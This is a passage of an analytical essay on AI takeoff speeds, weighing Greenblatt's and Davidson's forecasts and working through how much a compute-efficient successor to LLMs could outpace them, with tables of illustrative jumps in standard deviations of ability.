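Greenblatt is much more sceptical of the extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. He gives this about a 3% chance, assuming that no better-equipped group has already built powerful AI and nobody is deliberately holding back progress. At 30% of their peak speed, 32 H100s do about $10^{22}$ operations in two weeks, half of what Byrnes thinks a human-level system needs. The 3% is therefore roughly Greenblatt's probability for the fastest version of Byrnes's scenario.

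Greenblatt bases part of his argument on the huge sums investors have already put into AI. This is what we would expect if takeoff were gradual, because weaker systems would be valuable long before superintelligence. The scenario in which a small team makes a sudden jump gives no reason to expect such investment or its absence. He treats the investment as evidence of about two to one for a gradual takeoff. Someone who had thought the two scenarios equally likely should now give the sudden one a probability of one third, but someone who had given it 90% should still give it 82%. The investment is weaker evidence about a successor to LLMs, since it shows only how LLMs developed.

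Greenblatt has since raised his probability of fully automated research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). Earlier automation leaves less time for a jump beforehand, but it also puts more AI labour into looking for one.

### What takeoff models leave out

A widely discussed numerical model of takeoff assumes that no new paradigm arrives. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to 100%. His best guess is that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, or four factors of ten. If people did all the research, effective compute in the largest training run would grow by about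 half a factor of ten a year, so the passage would take

$$\frac{4}{0.5} = 8 \text{ years}$$

When he lets AI take over a growing share of the work and varies all the inputs, the median falls to three years.

Davidson uses his own judgement to allow for jumps outside the model. He puts the chance of a jump worth more than ten years of progress around the human range at about 6%. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly because of such jumps. In a 2023 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander objects that a new paradigm might get better results from fewer operations and could come at any time. He regards the model as a forecast of the current paradigm only.

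In 2023, Davidson estimated that developers could still increase the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips by 1,000 to 10,000 times, but that by 2030 they could increase it by only 10 to 100 times. Raising this share lets a developer scale up without waiting for new chips. LLMs are using up their room to do this, but a successor would start with almost none of the world's chips, so it would have nearly all of its room left. If it ran well on those chips, it could scale up faster than LLMs did.

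The forecasters behind *AI 2027* released a newer forecasting model in December 2025. It extrapolates METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can do, then estimates how much automated research would speed up progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asks whether the model should treat new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope. He also suspects that takeoff would be extremely fast if very capable AI arrived late, because so much compute would have accumulated by then and the first methods to work would use it inefficiently. This compute overhang argument conflicts with the model's results, in which early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff.

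### How much ability a factor of ten buys

Greenblatt measures AI ability against the spread of skill among people. A person one standard deviation (SD) above the median is better than 84% of their profession. In a profession of 2 million people, two SD above is about rank 50,000, four is about rank 63, and five is just above the best person. Writing for Redwood Research, he estimates that AI gains about 1.2 SD for every tenfold increase in effective compute.

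He starts with exam results. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by an average of 1.2 SD on five exams, with a range of 0.5 to 1.9, and had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. This implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SD for each tenfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each beat its predecessor by about 1 SD in competitive programming and mathematics, probably with ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning each time.

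Human brains suggest a higher figure. A brain one SD larger than average has about 12% more volume, and its owner scores about 0.3 SD higher on IQ tests. If compute is proportional to volume, a tenfold increase is worth

$$0.3 \times \frac{\log 10}{\log 1.12} \approx 6 \text{ SD}$$

Greenblatt lowers this to between 3 and 5 under other assumptions about how brain size corresponds to training compute. No human brain is close to ten times the average size, so the calculation extrapolates very far, and he gives it less weight than the results from AI, such as his estimate of 2 to 4 from AlphaGo Zero.

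The 1.2 applies when AI has already automated AI research and the gains come from better algorithms. He thinks the figure for today's AI is probably lower, but he can imagine it rising to between 4 and 6 around human level. If it did, AI would pass through the human range in months, or perhaps weeks.

### An illustration: four factors of ten

Suppose a start-up trains a new kind of AI with $10^{23}$ FLOP and shows that it works, and existing clusters could train it with $10^{27}$. These figures are illustrative but fit prices and capacity in late 2026. At $2 an hour for an H100, the small run would cost about $185,000. The large one would occupy the Colossus 2 datacenter for 26 days.

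Going straight to the large run means an increase of four factors of ten. At 1.2 SD per factor, the successor improves by 4.8 SD, about the distance from the median professional to the best in a field of 2 million. At 4 SD per factor, it improves by 16 SD, which has no clear human equivalent, since Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends around 7 to 9 SD above the median.

However, this improvement is larger than the jump in the best available AI. LLMs already train on the big clusters, so part of the 4.8 SD only brings the successor level with them. Let $m$ be the LLM's compute multiple, meaning how many times more training compute an LLM needs than the successor to perform equally well. Let $s$ be the successor's training compute as a share of the best LLM's, and $k$ the gain in SD per factor of ten. If $k$ is the same for both, the successor's lead over the best LLM is

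$$J = k \log_{10}(m\,s)$$

Assume that the best LLM was also trained with $10^{27}$ FLOP and that $m$ is 400, the size of Greenblatt's two-year jump. After the small run, the successor performs like an LLM trained with $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which puts it 1.7 SD below the best LLM. After the large run, it is 3.1 SD above. If $m$ were 1, the same scale-up would only bring the successor level with the best LLM. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts something like this, with progress resuming wherever LLMs stopped.

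The table compares three kinds of inheritance.

| | No inheritance | Compute only | Compute and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level, compared with the best LLM | 1.7 SD below | 1.7 SD below | About level |
| Level after the large run | 3.1 SD above | 3.1 SD above | 3.1 SD above |
| Successor's own step | 4.8 SD, at about 0.6 a year | 4.8 SD at once | 3.1 SD at once, or in stages |
| Time to reach full scale | About 8 years | 26 days of computing | 26–29 days of computing, plus any testing between stages |

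A successor that inherits nothing from LLMs needs chips that nobody yet makes in quantity. At Davidson's rate of half an order of magnitude (about 3-fold) per year, it passes today's best LLM after nearly three years. But if LLMs keep improving 15-fold a year, they gain about 1.4 SD annually, more than twice the successor's gain, so it never catches up unless they slow down. Davidson's rate may be too low, since AI has progressed faster than he expected in 2023. At 15-fold a year, the successor would reach full scale in only 3.4 years, though it would have trouble keeping up that pace without the LLM industry's chips.

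With inherited compute, the 8 years shrink to 26 days of computing, though preparing the software and repeating failed runs could add months. The best available AI then improves by 3.1 SD from one model to the next, which is equivalent to about 2.2 years of progress at 15-fold a year. The only public warning might be a demonstration that performed well below the LLMs of the day.

Inherited knowledge raises the starting level, since a hybrid built around the best LLM starts out about as capable as that LLM. The table leaves the final level unchanged because Apple's distillation experiments suggest that a teacher mostly provides a head start. The final level would be lower if Byrnes is right that imitation hinders learning, and it could be higher if the LLM and the successor had complementary strengths.

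Inherited knowledge therefore does not in itself reduce the jump above LLMs. It makes a smoother path more attractive, because the hybrid is useful from the start and its developer can sell each larger version. The successor's own ability would put it 0.7 SD above the best LLM at $10^{25}$ FLOP, 1.9 SD at $10^{26}$ and 3.1 SD at $10^{27}$. Training at every intermediate size adds only about 11% to the total compute, or three days on Colossus 2, but a developer that skipped those sizes might gain time over a rival by not testing and releasing each version.

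### The inputs that matter most

Changing one input at a time gives very different jumps.

| Change to the illustration | Lead over the best LLM |
|---|---|
| None ($m = 400$, equal compute, 1.2 SD per factor of ten) | 3.1 SD |
| LLMs need 10 times as much compute as the successor | 1.2 SD |
| LLMs need 10,000 times as much | 4.8 SD |
| The successor gets a tenth of the compute | 1.9 SD |
| The successor gets a hundredth of the compute | 0.7 SD |
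| The successor gains 4 SD per factor of ten from the same start | 14.3 SD |

Researchers have measured compute multiples only for close successors, and only in small training runs. Diffusion models trained from scratch need roughly 3 to 18 times as much compute as LLMs, so $m$ is below 1 and there is no jump. For distant successors, the multiple is a matter of judgement. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like learner would need less than a thousandth of the compute used for LLMs in 2022. If he were right and LLMs had become no more efficient since then, $m$ would be more than 1,000 and the lead more than 3.6 SD.

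The estimate of available compute rests on better evidence, because Epoch AI has counted the chips and their speeds are known. But nobody can measure in advance how many of those chips a company would give to an unproven method, which is a business decision. A developer with a small share could also train for longer, since a tenth of Colossus 2 could finish the large run in about 260 days. An outsider who could rent only enough for $10^{24}$ FLOP would end up 0.5 SD behind the best LLM even with $m$ at 400. To overtake it, the outsider would need a method more than 1,000 times as efficient, or a partner with a large cluster.

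Several inputs depend on how much the successor differs from an LLM. A close successor twice as efficient as an LLM would run well on existing chips and could start from converted weights, but it would lead by only 0.4 SD. A distant successor that was 10,000 times as efficient but used existing chips only a tenth as well would lead by 3.6 SD, though it might start well below LLMs if nobody could combine it with one. A large jump therefore requires a large gain in efficiency, which no experiment on close successors has shown.

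The gain per tenfold increase in compute has the largest effect in the table, but the evidence for it is weak. Exam scores support a value near 1 for LLMs, but nobody has measured it for a successor. If the successor's gain differs from that of LLMs, the compute multiple also changes with scale. For example, if each doubling of compute gave a successor as much new ability as a 1,000-fold increase gives an LLM, a 10,000-fold increase in the successor's compute would match a $10^{40}$-fold increase in LLM compute, and effective compute would no longer be a useful measure.

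The size of the estimated jump also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Greenblatt thinks ranks may work better than standard deviations near the top of the human range, and guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank 20-fold. If a system matches the 100,000th-best person in a field of 2 million, a 400-fold gain in effective compute would bring it to about 40th place on the rank scale and about second on the standard-deviation scale. He expects ranks to understate progress beyond the best humans.

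How much the jump matters also depends on when it comes. Greenblatt's median forecast is that effective compute will grow a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, even without a change of paradigm. A 400-fold jump equals about two years of progress at the pace he described in 2025, but only about five months at the forecast pace.
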